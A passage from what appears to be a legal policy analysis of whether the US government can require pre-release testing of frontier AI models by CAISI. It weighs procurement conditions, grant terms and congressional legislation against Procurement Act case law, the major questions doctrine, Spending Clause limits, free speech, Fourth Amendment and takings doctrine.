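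In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit gave the fullest criticism of *Kahn*. It held that section 101 gives the President no power because it is a statement of purpose, and that section 121(a) concerns only the Act's operative provisions. Even if the purpose did count, the court said, it was to make the federal contracting system efficient, not the contractors. The court also looked at how early Presidents had used the Act. Eisenhower, for example, set rules for government motor pools and told agencies to get new flags when Hawaii became a state. No President expressly relied on the Act to set rules for contractors until Carter in 1978. Because the court was confident in this reading, it did not decide whether the mandate raised a major question.

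These three rulings were preliminary, so each court decided only that the challengers would probably win. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* in April 2023, upholding the mandate and holding that the major questions doctrine did not apply. Biden revoked the mandate the next month, and in December the Ninth Circuit vacated its decision as moot. *Mayes* is no longer binding, though another court may still find its reasoning persuasive.

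### The minimum wage cases

In April 2021, Biden had also ordered agencies to require a $15 hourly minimum wage on federal contracts. The Labor Department applied this rule even to companies that needed a federal permit but sold the government nothing, including one that ran rafting trips on rivers in Colorado.

In *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Tenth Circuit ruled two to one against the rafting company. It accepted that the Act covers services supplied to the public on federal land and that better pay could improve those services. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025.

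The Ninth Circuit came to the opposite conclusion in *Nebraska v. Su* in November 2024, also by two votes to one. Like the Sixth Circuit, the majority held that the Act's statement of purpose gives the President no power, and it found that no operative provision authorized a minimum wage. It also faulted the Labor Department for not considering alternatives.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the wage order in *Texas v. Trump* in February 2025, less than three years after blocking the vaccine mandate. The court emphasized that Congress had authorized policies the President "considers necessary", which leaves much of the judgment to the President. It did not think a wage rule for contractors was significant enough to be a major question. President Trump revoked the order a month later, but the courts still disagree about the Act.

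### Executive Order 14398

Trump has used contract conditions as actively as Biden did. A January 2025 order told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that violated anti-discrimination law. Executive Order 14398, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (March 26, 2026), required a new clause in federal contracts and subcontracts and told the FAR Council to introduce it through a deviation from the FAR, as Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398 With FAR 52.222-90* (2026) explains.

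The clause, FAR 52.222-90, prohibits "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Agencies had to put it into new solicitations from April 24 and into existing contracts by July 24, according to Faegre Drinker's *FAR Council Issues Model Deviation FAR Clause and Guidance*. Contractors must give agencies records on request and include the clause in subcontracts at every tier. If a company refuses to add the clause to an existing contract, the contracting officer should consider terminating it for convenience. Violating the clause is a ground for suspension or debarment.

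A President could use the same procedure for AI testing. The clause went from an executive order into new solicitations in 29 days, and a testing order could replace the demand for records with a demand for access to a model. The order also treats compliance as material to payment under the False Claims Act. A similar provision in a testing order would help the government if a developer lied about a test and then argued that the test had not mattered to the agency.

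The order has also attracted lawsuits. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia filed *Maryland v. Hegseth* on June 10, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Contractors Face Uncertainty as Multi-State Coalition Challenges Executive Order* (2026). Their complaint targets the agencies that carried out the order, not the order itself. According to the article, they argue that the agencies exceeded their statutory authority, skipped public comment and used terms too vague to follow.

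In a separate suit, the National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education and two minority trade associations challenge the order directly. They claim that it violates the First Amendment and exceeds the President's power under the Procurement Act, according to Proskauer's *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities Challenged in Federal Lawsuit*. The National Law Review reports their argument that threatening contractors with the False Claims Act has no "close nexus" to buying efficiently.

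They sued in Maryland, which is in the Fourth Circuit. In February 2026, the Fourth Circuit vacated an injunction against Trump's earlier DEI orders. But in *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), it found a contract condition too remote from purchasing. The Labor Department had tried to apply anti-discrimination rules to insurers because they sold workers' compensation policies to federal contractors. The court assumed that *Kahn*'s test was correct and held that the rules failed it.

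### Testing a model the government will use

If a President ordered every agency to have CAISI test a chatbot before staff used it, the order would tell agencies how to use a power they already have, which even the Eleventh Circuit allows. Section 3306 lets an agency specify the minimum performance it needs, and testing is an ordinary way to check whether a chatbot meets that minimum. The Labor Department, for example, needs a chatbot that does not give employers the wrong overtime rules or reveal claimants' records. Congress also listed inspection among the activities that the Act is meant to make efficient, so the order would fit the Sixth Circuit's view that the Act concerns the government's own purchasing system.

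A developer would have a much stronger objection if the order required the test before the model's public release. The Labor Department needs to know whether a chatbot works before its own staff rely on it, but it can normally test the chatbot after the launch. The government might answer that an early test would leave time to fix faults, or that criminals could study a released chatbot for months and learn how to attack the agency's copy. Courts in the D.C. Circuit would probably find these reasons sufficient. A court that reads the Act narrowly would probably ask why the agency could not keep using the old model until it had tested the new one.

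Requiring a developer to hold a launch after a bad test result would be even harder to justify, because the requirement would mainly protect people other than the agency. It may be good policy, but it is hard to describe as a specification for something the agency is buying.

### Testing every frontier model a vendor makes

Now suppose the order imposed the firm-wide condition. The Labor Department could then buy the overtime chatbot only if CAISI had tested all the developer's frontier models before release, including the one for protein design.

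The government would first argue that the President may set any purchasing policy reasonably linked to economy and efficiency. *Kahn* and *Chao* support this. In the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, the government would probably lose on this argument, because those courts would require it to identify the provision that lets the Labor Department make demands about a protein model. The government could reply that agencies already assess whether a vendor is responsible. That would justify asking a vendor about its safety practices, but probably not controlling the release of a product the agency does not intend to buy.

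Next, the government would have to show that dangerous models raise its own costs. This seems easy to show for hacking, because agencies run thousands of networks and have to pay for repairs after a break-in. The connection is less direct for biology, where the government would have to rely on the cost of responding to an epidemic. *Kahn* accepted savings that would reach the government only through the national economy. Opponents would answer that almost any national problem eventually costs the government money. On this reasoning, a President could make contractors stop selling cigarettes because smoking increases the cost of Medicare.

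The government would also need to argue that testing federal vendors would prevent much of this harm. Several leading developers sell to federal agencies, so the condition could cover many of the strongest models. But a vendor might leave the federal market to avoid it. The D.C. Circuit did not require proof in *Chao*, so a written prediction supported by some evidence would probably be enough in that court.

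Firm-wide conditions have precedents. In 2008 President Bush ordered contractors to use E-Verify, a federal system for checking whether employees may work in the United States. The resulting FAR clause generally covers all of a contractor's new hires in the country, including those who never work on a federal contract. A federal trial court in Maryland upheld the requirement in 2009. But federal law already barred employers from knowingly hiring people without permission to work, whereas no general law forbids releasing an untested model.

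The government would then have to reconcile the order with section 3306, which limits restrictive terms but allows those "authorized by law". It could argue that an order under section 121(a) provides that authorization. This argument is close to circular, because section 121(a) requires the order to be consistent with section 3306. A Court of Federal Claims judge ruled against a similar blanket requirement in *MVL USA v. United States* (2025). Biden had ordered agencies to require labor agreements on large construction projects, and agencies had done so even where their own market research showed that this would reduce competition.

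The remaining dispute would be over the major questions doctrine. A developer would argue that controlling the release of every frontier model means controlling an industry in which companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that Congress has debated such control without enacting it. The government would respond that the order affects perhaps a dozen companies, not a fifth of the workforce, and that each can decline federal business. It could add that testing concerns what companies do with their products, which puts it on the permitted side of the Fifth Circuit's distinction. The developer has the better argument, because the doctrine depends on economic and political significance, and a rule for a dozen companies can have a great deal of both. The government's aim of influencing sales to the public also makes the order look more like regulation than purchasing.

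The table gives the likely result in each circuit, if its judges follow their most relevant decision.

| Circuit | Most relevant decision | Test before the government uses a model | Test of every frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. | *Kahn*, *Chao* | Accept | Probably accept, unless it treats the order as a major question |
| Fourth | *Liberty Mutual* | Accept | Uncertain |
| Fifth | *Louisiana*, *Texas* | Accept | Probably reject as a major question |
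| Sixth | *Kentucky* | Accept | Reject |
| Ninth | *Nebraska* | Accept | Probably reject |
| Tenth | *Bradford* | Accept | Uncertain |
| Eleventh | *Georgia* | Accept | Reject |

The Supreme Court has never decided how far the President's power under section 121(a) extends, but it might do so if lower courts issued conflicting rulings on an AI order. Companies can often sue where they are based, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both headquartered in San Francisco, could probably challenge the order in the Ninth Circuit and avoid *Kahn*.

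Careful drafting could improve the order's chances. When the Justice Department defended Clinton's strike order, it emphasized that the President had made a general finding about efficiency and that officials would check that finding against the facts of each case before acting. A testing order could likewise set out the cost of past attacks on federal networks and exempt models that posed no plausible risk to them. Both steps would strengthen the link that the D.C. Circuit requires, but they would do little in the Sixth or Eleventh Circuit, where the objection is that the President lacks the power regardless of the reasons.

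### Public comment and class deviations

Even a lawful condition can fail if agencies adopt it by the wrong procedure. The general statute on federal rulemaking exempts contracts from public comment, but section 1707 of title 41 separately requires it for any procurement policy, regulation, procedure or form that has a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. The agency must normally publish the proposal, allow at least 30 days for comments and wait 60 days from publication before the rule takes effect.

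A senior purchasing official can waive these requirements if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make them impracticable. A rule issued this way is temporary, and the agency must still invite comments before making it final. A waiver would be easy to defend if CAISI learned that a model able to break into hospital networks was three weeks from release, but much harder to defend for a permanent testing program that officials had been planning for a year.

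Agencies often avoid this delay with class deviations, which they can describe as temporary rather than as new regulations. According to Arnold & Porter's *State AGs File Suit to Block Agency Actions Implementing DEI Executive Order* (2026), the states in *Maryland v. Hegseth* claim that agencies evaded the required notice and comment when they did this for the DEI clause. Their argument is strong because a clause that every agency must put in its contracts has the same practical effect as a regulation. GSA's position on its AI clause is somewhat better because it took public comments on a draft before issuing the deviation.

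A successful challenge on this ground would not permanently prevent a testing requirement, because the agencies could publish the clause and start again. But a developer could release several models in the meantime.

### If Congress writes the condition

Most of these difficulties would disappear if Congress imposed the condition itself. The Supreme Court recognized in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. The Eleventh Circuit noted that this power belongs first to Congress and that a President has only the part Congress has delegated.

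Congress could bar agencies from buying AI from any developer that had not given CAISI 30 days to test each frontier model before release. Courts would then not need to decide whether the condition was closely enough linked to economical purchasing, and the statute's explicit wording would resolve the major questions objection. The condition would be "authorized by law" under section 3306, and agencies could require resellers to pass it on to developers. It would also last longer than an executive order, which the next President can revoke immediately. Developers could still bring claims under the First Amendment or over their trade secrets.

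Congress has imposed firm-wide conditions on contractors before, as when it restricted the use of Chinese telecommunications equipment. With AI, it has come closer to regulating what agencies buy than to using procurement to control the release of models. The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying or using it, but it did not become law.

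The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and would forbid developers to deploy advanced models without taking part. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Because the bill would rely on Congress's power to regulate commerce and not on federal contracts, it would also cover developers that have never sold anything to the government.

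## Constitutional limits on conditions attached to federal money

Even if Congress itself made testing a condition of federal money, developers could argue that it had exceeded its powers. Congress attaches conditions to money under the Spending Clause, which lets it tax and spend for the "general welfare". Courts developed many of the limits on that power in disputes between states and the federal government, and those limits only partly protect companies. Companies rely more on the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fifth, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

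### Conditions on money for states

Congress cannot order a state to run a federal program, but it can pay the state to do so. Suppose Congress offered states money for new software in their unemployment offices, on the condition that the offices use only AI models CAISI had tested before release.

Congress would have to state a testing condition clearly. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities sued under a federal law that declared a right to "appropriate treatment". Pennsylvania had taken money under that law, but the Supreme Court held that the state did not owe the residents this treatment, because Congress had not clearly made the right a condition of the money. The Court compared a grant to a contract, whose terms the state must accept knowingly. A condition that unemployment offices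 use "suitably evaluated" AI would probably fail, because a state official could not tell from those words that CAISI had to test the model before its release.

The Court set out a fuller test in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Transportation Department to withhold 5% of a state's highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost 7–2. The Court required that the spending serve the general welfare, which it left largely to Congress to judge, that the condition be clear, and that the condition relate to the purpose of the money. The Court thought the drinking age was related to the purpose of highway money because young people were driving to states with lower age limits to drink. Justice O'Connor dissented, partly because the law also stopped many young people who had no plans to drive from drinking.

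Testing the models that unemployment offices use is plainly related to paying for their software. The connection would be harder to find if the state also had to make every AI developer within its borders submit to testing. But courts have seldom treated this as a serious obstacle. According to a case law analysis by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, no court had ever struck down a federal law for lacking such a connection.

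Under *Dole*, Congress also may not pay a state to do something the Constitution forbids, such as censoring newspapers. Finally, the threat of losing money may pressure a state but must not compel it.

The Court first found compulsion in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to adults earning up to 133% of the poverty level. A state that refused could lose the Medicaid money it already received. Chief Justice Roberts called this threat a "gun to the head", and seven justices found it unconstitutional.

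South Dakota risked less than half of 1% of its budget in *Dole*, while the average state stood to lose more than 10% in the Medicaid case. Roberts declined to say where between these figures compulsion begins. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) adds that few federal programs come close to Medicaid in size, so the ruling may have little effect on other conditions. A state that lost only its money for unemployment software would have almost no chance of proving compulsion.

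The rule against compulsion protects states because they are separate governments within the federal system. An AI company cannot use it to claim a right to federal business, however much revenue it would lose. The clear-notice rule also protects companies. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a deaf and legally blind woman sued a private physical therapy firm that took federal health money and had refused to provide a sign-language interpreter. The Court ruled out damages for emotional distress because the firm had no clear notice when it took the money that it might owe them. A developer could make the same argument against a penalty it could not have foreseen from the terms of its grant.

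### How hard the government may press a company

Drug manufacturers recently tested how much economic pressure the government can put on a private firm. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required officials to negotiate the prices that Medicare, the federal health program for older people, pays for certain drugs. A manufacturer that does not agree on a price owes a daily tax that begins at 185.71% of the drug's price and reaches 1,900% after 270 days. The tax applies to all sales of the drug, including those outside Medicare. To avoid the tax without agreeing on a price, the manufacturer must withdraw all its drugs from two federal programs.

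Bristol Myers Squibb and Janssen argued that Medicare's drug price negotiations were not voluntary, since the government pays for almost half of the prescription drugs sold in the country. In September 2025 a divided Third Circuit rejected their claims. In its opinion, reprinted in Bristol Myers Squibb's *Appendix* (2025) to its later Supreme Court petition, the court emphasized that no law compels a company to take part in Medicare. Bloomberg Law's *J&J, Bristol Myers Lose Bid to Revive Suit Over Drug Price Talks* (2025) quotes the court's view that "economic hardship is not equivalent to legal compulsion".

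According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Boehringer Ingelheim Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. HHS*, the Supreme Court refused on May 18, 2026, to hear appeals from six manufacturers, one of which had asked whether Medicare's drug price negotiation program was "immune from scrutiny" because it relied on economic coercion. Bullock's *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat* counts at least eighteen rulings against the industry and notes that the refusals do not settle the constitutional questions.

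An AI vendor that refused a testing clause would lose a contract but owe no special tax, so its coercion claim would be weaker than the drug manufacturers'. However, the manufacturers' dispute concerned drugs that Medicare was paying for. A developer could distinguish its case if the Labor Department bought its overtime chatbot and also demanded access to its protein-design model, which the department was not buying.

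### Free speech and federal benefits

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if that person is not entitled to the benefit. Robert Sindermann taught at a Texas state college that did not renew his contract after he publicly criticized its governing board. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that his lack of tenure did not defeat his free speech claim, because the college could not drop him for his criticism even if it could have dropped him for no reason.

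*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this protection to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county, whose commissioners ended his contract after he often criticized them in print. The Court held that a contractor can sue over such retaliation, but that judges must consider the government's legitimate interests as a customer. It left open whether a firm bidding for its first contract has the same protection. The Labor Department therefore could not cancel its chatbot contract to punish the developer's chief executive for criticizing the President. Anthropic has made this kind of claim against the Pentagon.

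Grant recipients have made similar claims since 2025. The Ninth Circuit held in May 2026 that cuts to University of California research grants probably violated the First Amendment because the administration was trying to suppress views it disliked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that Seventh Circuit judges sounded more skeptical of an Illinois nonprofit's claim. A testing rule that treated all developers alike would be much easier to defend than either set of cuts.

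A testing clause differs from retaliation because the vendor accepts it in advance. The Court has upheld some advance conditions on speech when they covered only the activity the government was paying for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it allowed the government to bar staff at federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. The clinics could still use their own money to discuss abortion in a separate program.

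By contrast, the Court rejected a funding condition in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded private groups to fight AIDS abroad on two conditions, according to the Free Speech Center. A group could not spend the money on promoting the legalization of prostitution, and it had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. Even if a group kept its federally funded work separate from its other work, it could not profess a belief in one and contradict it in the other.

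Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may specify the activities it wants to fund, but may not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". He admitted that the line was "hardly clear", because Congress can define a program to include almost any condition. The Labor Department could define its program as buying chatbots only from developers that have all their models tested, which would seem to make the protein-design model part of the purchase. Roberts warned against defining programs this way.

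The Supreme Court ruled on the same dispute again in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). It let the government apply the policy requirement to the groups' foreign affiliates, because foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A developer based and operating in France would therefore have trouble relying on the 2013 decision.

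Conditions that reach beyond the funded program can be valid. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned a law under which a whole university could lose federal money if one of its schools gave military recruiters less access than other employers. Several law schools objected because the military excluded openly gay people. The Court unanimously upheld the law. It held that letting recruiters in was conduct rather than speech, and that any emails or notices about their visits were incidental to that conduct. Because Congress could have directly required the schools to admit recruiters, it could also make recruiter access a condition of funding.

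Whether a condition reaches conduct outside the funded program matters only if the condition burdens a constitutional right. A requirement to give testers access to a model looks more like a requirement to admit military recruiters to campus than a requirement to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

### Whether AI models are speech

A developer would have a stronger case if courts decided that its models, or the text they produce, were protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used heavily before his suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed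 to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

Older cases about software favor developers somewhat more. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas, although the government can still regulate what the code does. The argument is weaker for a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn the developer's ideas. But a developer that publishes weights for researchers to study could fairly say it was communicating something.

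Even a ruling that a chatbot's answers are speech would not make every test unconstitutional. When CAISI tests a model in private, the developer still controls how the model answers the public. The developer has a much stronger speech claim if the government makes it publish something or keeps a model from its users.

### Access to the model an agency is buying

The Labor Department asks to test the overtime chatbot before the developer releases it, and CAISI wants a version with reduced safeguards. The developer might object that its model's refusals express the company's values and that the government is making it build a model that produces content the company finds abhorrent. It could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

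The government would almost certainly win. Colorado's law applied to the designer's business generally, whereas the developer can decline this one contract. CAISI's testers also wouldn't think that an attack program written in a closed test expressed the company's opinions. And the condition concerns the product the government is paying for, as in *Rust*.

### Access to every unreleased model

If the Labor Department also demanded access to the protein-design model, the developer would cite the 2013 AIDS decision, because the department would be using a chatbot contract to control a model the contract doesn't cover. But in that case the government wanted the groups to state a belief, and here it wants access. Congress could probably require every developer that sells across state lines to submit its models for testing, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. If so, the reasoning in *FAIR* suggests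 that Congress could also make that access a condition of federal money.

The developer might have a stronger claim under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. It held that a hotel must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before being punished for refusing. A company's unreleased models are at least as private as a guest register.

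The government would reply that the vendor had consented. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let officials inspect his accounts, and the Supreme Court held that they could use what they found against him. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. Zap's agreement covered records connected with his government work, though, so the case gives less support for inspecting files on a model that no agency has ordered. If Congress itself imposed the condition and let a developer contest a demand before losing its contract, the condition would probably survive a constitutional challenge.

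### Publishing the results

Suppose the contract requires the developer to post CAISI's findings on its own website, including a statement that the protein model "poses an unacceptable risk". This is compelled speech about a product outside the purchase, so the 2013 decision helps the developer most here. A court might accept a duty to publish a test score, because *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) gives the government more freedom to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts. But calling a risk unacceptable is a judgment, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined controversial categories such as hate speech.

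The nearest AI case challenges another California law, which has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of the data they used to build their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction normally requires that a win be likely. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The case is about what a developer must say about its model, so it may never settle whether the model's own output is speech.

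The government could avoid most of this dispute by publishing the findings itself. The First Amendment does not stop CAISI from stating its own opinion, and the developer could publish a reply. Any contract the developer had to sign could include a disclaimer like the one in the Medicare agreements, which state that the phrase "maximum fair price" does not reflect the manufacturer's own views. The developer could still object that the published findings revealed its trade secrets.

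### Delaying release until the government is satisfied

Here the developer would argue that the government was imposing a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech before it happens. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech. The wording "until the government is satisfied" makes the problem worse, because officials could hold back a model for any reason, including its political answers.

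A federal trial court in Washington, D.C. struck down a similar contract term in *Board of Trustees of Leland Stanford Junior University v. Sullivan* (1991). The National Institutes of Health wanted Stanford to study an artificial heart device under a contract that let officials block publication of preliminary results. The court distinguished *Rust* because clinic staff in that case could speak freely outside the funded project, while the Stanford researchers could not publish these results anywhere. It also found the standard for blocking publication too vague. A developer whose contract stopped it from publishing a model's weights could make both arguments.

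The government's best answer is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writings to the agency before publishing them, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The Supreme Court made him give up his profits, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Courts can therefore enforce an agreement to submit to official review before publication. The precedent may be weaker for AI developers, because Snepp had learned secrets in a position of trust, while a developer builds its model with its own money.

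The outcome would depend largely on whether the court considered releasing a model to be speech. If it saw the release as the sale of a machine, a delay would raise no more First Amendment difficulty than a delay in approving a new drug. It might also take the intermediate approach of *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that a law forcing the sale of TikTok affected speech, and upheld it on national security grounds under a moderately demanding test.

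A narrower hold would be more likely to be upheld. The illustrative clause lists specific capabilities and sets a deadline for testers, which would leave officials little room to suppress a model because they disliked its opinions. A right to quick review by a judge would also help, since the Supreme Court required this of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). An open-ended hold on models the government was not buying would probably be struck down if the court treated their release as speech.

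### Trade secrets and takings

A developer's training methods and model weights are valuable partly because rivals do not have them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data to register pesticides, and it objected when the agency wanted to disclose the data and use them to judge competitors' applications. The Court decided Monsanto's claim to each set of data based on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted it.

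| Date of submission | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possible taking |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with disclosure of health and safety data allowed | No taking |

A testing contract should therefore state in advance what CAISI may see, keep and share. A developer that signs knowing CAISI will publish a summary has little basis for a claim over its publication. The developer would have a good claim if CAISI promised secrecy and later gave the details to a competitor. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, applies the same reasoning to California's data law. It notes that the law covers models released before it was enacted, which could strengthen xAI's claim because the company could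 not have known about the duty when it built those models.

Many tests would not reveal a trade secret. Testers who type questions into a protein model learn what it can do but not how the developer trained it. Handing over the weights would be different, because anyone who copied them would have the whole model. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, which gives developers some protection, though not against foreign hackers.

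Developers would argue that *Monsanto* does not apply to a firm-wide condition. In that case, the Court treated pesticide registration as a benefit that Monsanto received in exchange for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a similar special benefit. The First Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients to sell there. A developer could say that releasing a protein model to biologists is likewise an ordinary business activity. But a procurement condition is attached to a federal contract, which is a benefit, and the developer could still release the protein model if it gave up the chatbot contract.

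The Supreme Court applies a stricter test to conditions on land permits. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a landowner wanted to build on a Florida wetland, and officials demanded that he give up more of his land or pay to improve public wetlands elsewhere. The Court held that such a demand must be clearly connected and roughly proportionate to the project's harm, even when officials ask for money or refuse the permit. If this test applied to purchasing, the Labor Department would have trouble showing that a demand for access to a protein model was proportionate to the risks of an overtime chatbot.

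The Third Circuit declined to apply the land-use test to drug prices, and added that the Medicare program would pass it anyway. Declining to apply the test seems right for contracts too, because a landowner already has a right to use the land and needs a permit only to exercise it, while no company has a right to sell the government an AI model.

Winning a takings claim would not usually stop the test. The developer would sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims while testing continued. According to the Institute for Law & AI commentary on xAI's suit, no company is known to have persuaded a court to treat the loss of a trade secret as an automatic taking, so the developer would probably have to prove its expectations and losses in detail. If the government leaked the weights of a leading model, however, it could owe enormous compensation.

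### Grant terms that Congress did not authorize

The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so an agency may attach a condition only if Congress has authorized it. The most detailed recent ruling on this point is the Ninth Circuit's *County of King v. Turner*, issued on August 25, 2026. After awarding grants for homelessness services and transportation, two federal departments told 31 cities, counties and local agencies to accept new terms based on President Trump's executive orders. The local governments, which stood to lose billions of dollars, had to certify, among other things, that they ran no programs that violated anti-discrimination law.

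The departments relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in any program that receives federal money. The court accepted that the departments could require fair treatment in the programs they funded. But the certification covered "any programs" the recipient ran, and Congress had not authorized that. A grant condition for AI would face the same objection if a developer took federal money to build a model for reading cancer scans and the agency also demanded to test the developer's chatbots.

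The Department of Housing and Urban Development also had statutory authority to set terms for running its homelessness program in an "effective and efficient manner", and it used this authority to forbid recipients to use the money to promote "gender ideology" or elective abortions. The court read the phrase narrowly, holding that because it came after seven specific duties, such as keeping proper accounts and reporting on progress, it covered only similar matters that would help the program work. Many grant statutes give agencies similar general powers. An agency could probably use one to test whether the cancer model misses tumors, but testing its hacking ability would need a closer connection to the purpose of the grant.

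Judge Bumatay, dissenting in part, thought that Congress had left these choices to the executive branch. He argued that a city's spending on unrelated political causes left less money for housing. His view would make it easier for an agency to argue that a dangerous model is a poor use of research money.

The same decision makes it harder to attach False Claims Act penalties to a testing condition. The departments had made recipients agree in advance that compliance with anti-discrimination law was "material" to payment. The court held that Congress had defined "material" in the Act and that agencies could not redefine it. Trump's 2026 order on contractors contains a similar statement, and the court's reading of the Act seems to apply there too.

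The court, citing *Pennhurst*, also objected to a requirement to check immigration status with a federal database or a government-approved "equivalent", because it was unclear what would qualify. A grant that required "testing acceptable to CAISI" without further detail would be open to the same objection. The plaintiffs were local governments, but a private recipient could also argue that Congress had not authorized the agency to impose a condition. The court did not decide the constitutional claims.

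In February, the Fourth Circuit had reached a result more favorable to the government in a challenge to Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity programs. A trial judge had blocked the orders' certification requirement partly because it covered all of a contractor's or grantee's operations, according to Dinsmore's *Court Blocks Enforcement of Anti-DEI Executive Orders*. The appeals court unanimously lifted the block, reasoning that recipients only had to certify that they obeyed anti-discrimination laws, "which the First Amendment doesn't confer a right to violate" (quoted in Saul Ewing's *Fourth Circuit Lifts Injunction on DEI Executive Orders*).

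The Fourth Circuit decided whether the certification violated free speech and due process on its face, while the Ninth Circuit decided whether Congress had authorized the departments' terms. The Fourth Circuit left open later challenges to particular uses of the certification. Ropes & Gray's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Executive Order Requiring Antidiscrimination* (2026) warns that a recipient may have to sign first and then defend its programs in a False Claims Act lawsuit. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning would help the government less with AI testing, because no existing law requires developers to submit their models for testing.

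The Seventh Circuit heard a similar challenge in January 2026. National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026) reports that the judges criticized the government most for failing to explain which diversity programs were unlawful. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that a federal judge in Maryland has refused to block Trump's 2026 order on contractors, finding that its critics had not shown that it likely violated free speech.

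Contract terms are somewhat less open than grant terms to the objection that Congress did not authorize them, because agencies have broad authority to negotiate what they buy. The President may also be able to rely on the Procurement Act.

A developer that defeated an unlawful grant condition might still have to wait for its money. In August 2026 an appeals court blocked the administration's mass freeze on Biden-era grants but held that it could not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). Courts have not settled whether ending a grant is a breach of contract. If it is, the developer may have to seek payment separately in the Court of Federal Claims. A startup that needed the grant to pay its staff might accept the testing condition rather than sue.

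## Grants, land and computing as sources of conditions

The leading AI developers, unlike many startups, hardly depend on federal grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI across all recipients. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in a single round in September 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also each donated $350,000 worth of access to their models to a Defense Department contest to build software that finds and repairs security flaws.

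If NSF offered one of these companies $5 million to study AI safety and asked to test all its models in return, the company could decline and pay for the study itself.

Universities find it much harder to refuse conditions on federal funding. Under a 2014 federal policy, an institution that took federal money for life sciences research had to review its experiments with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse, including privately funded ones. A similar condition could cover a university group that builds a protein-design model and plans to publish its weights.

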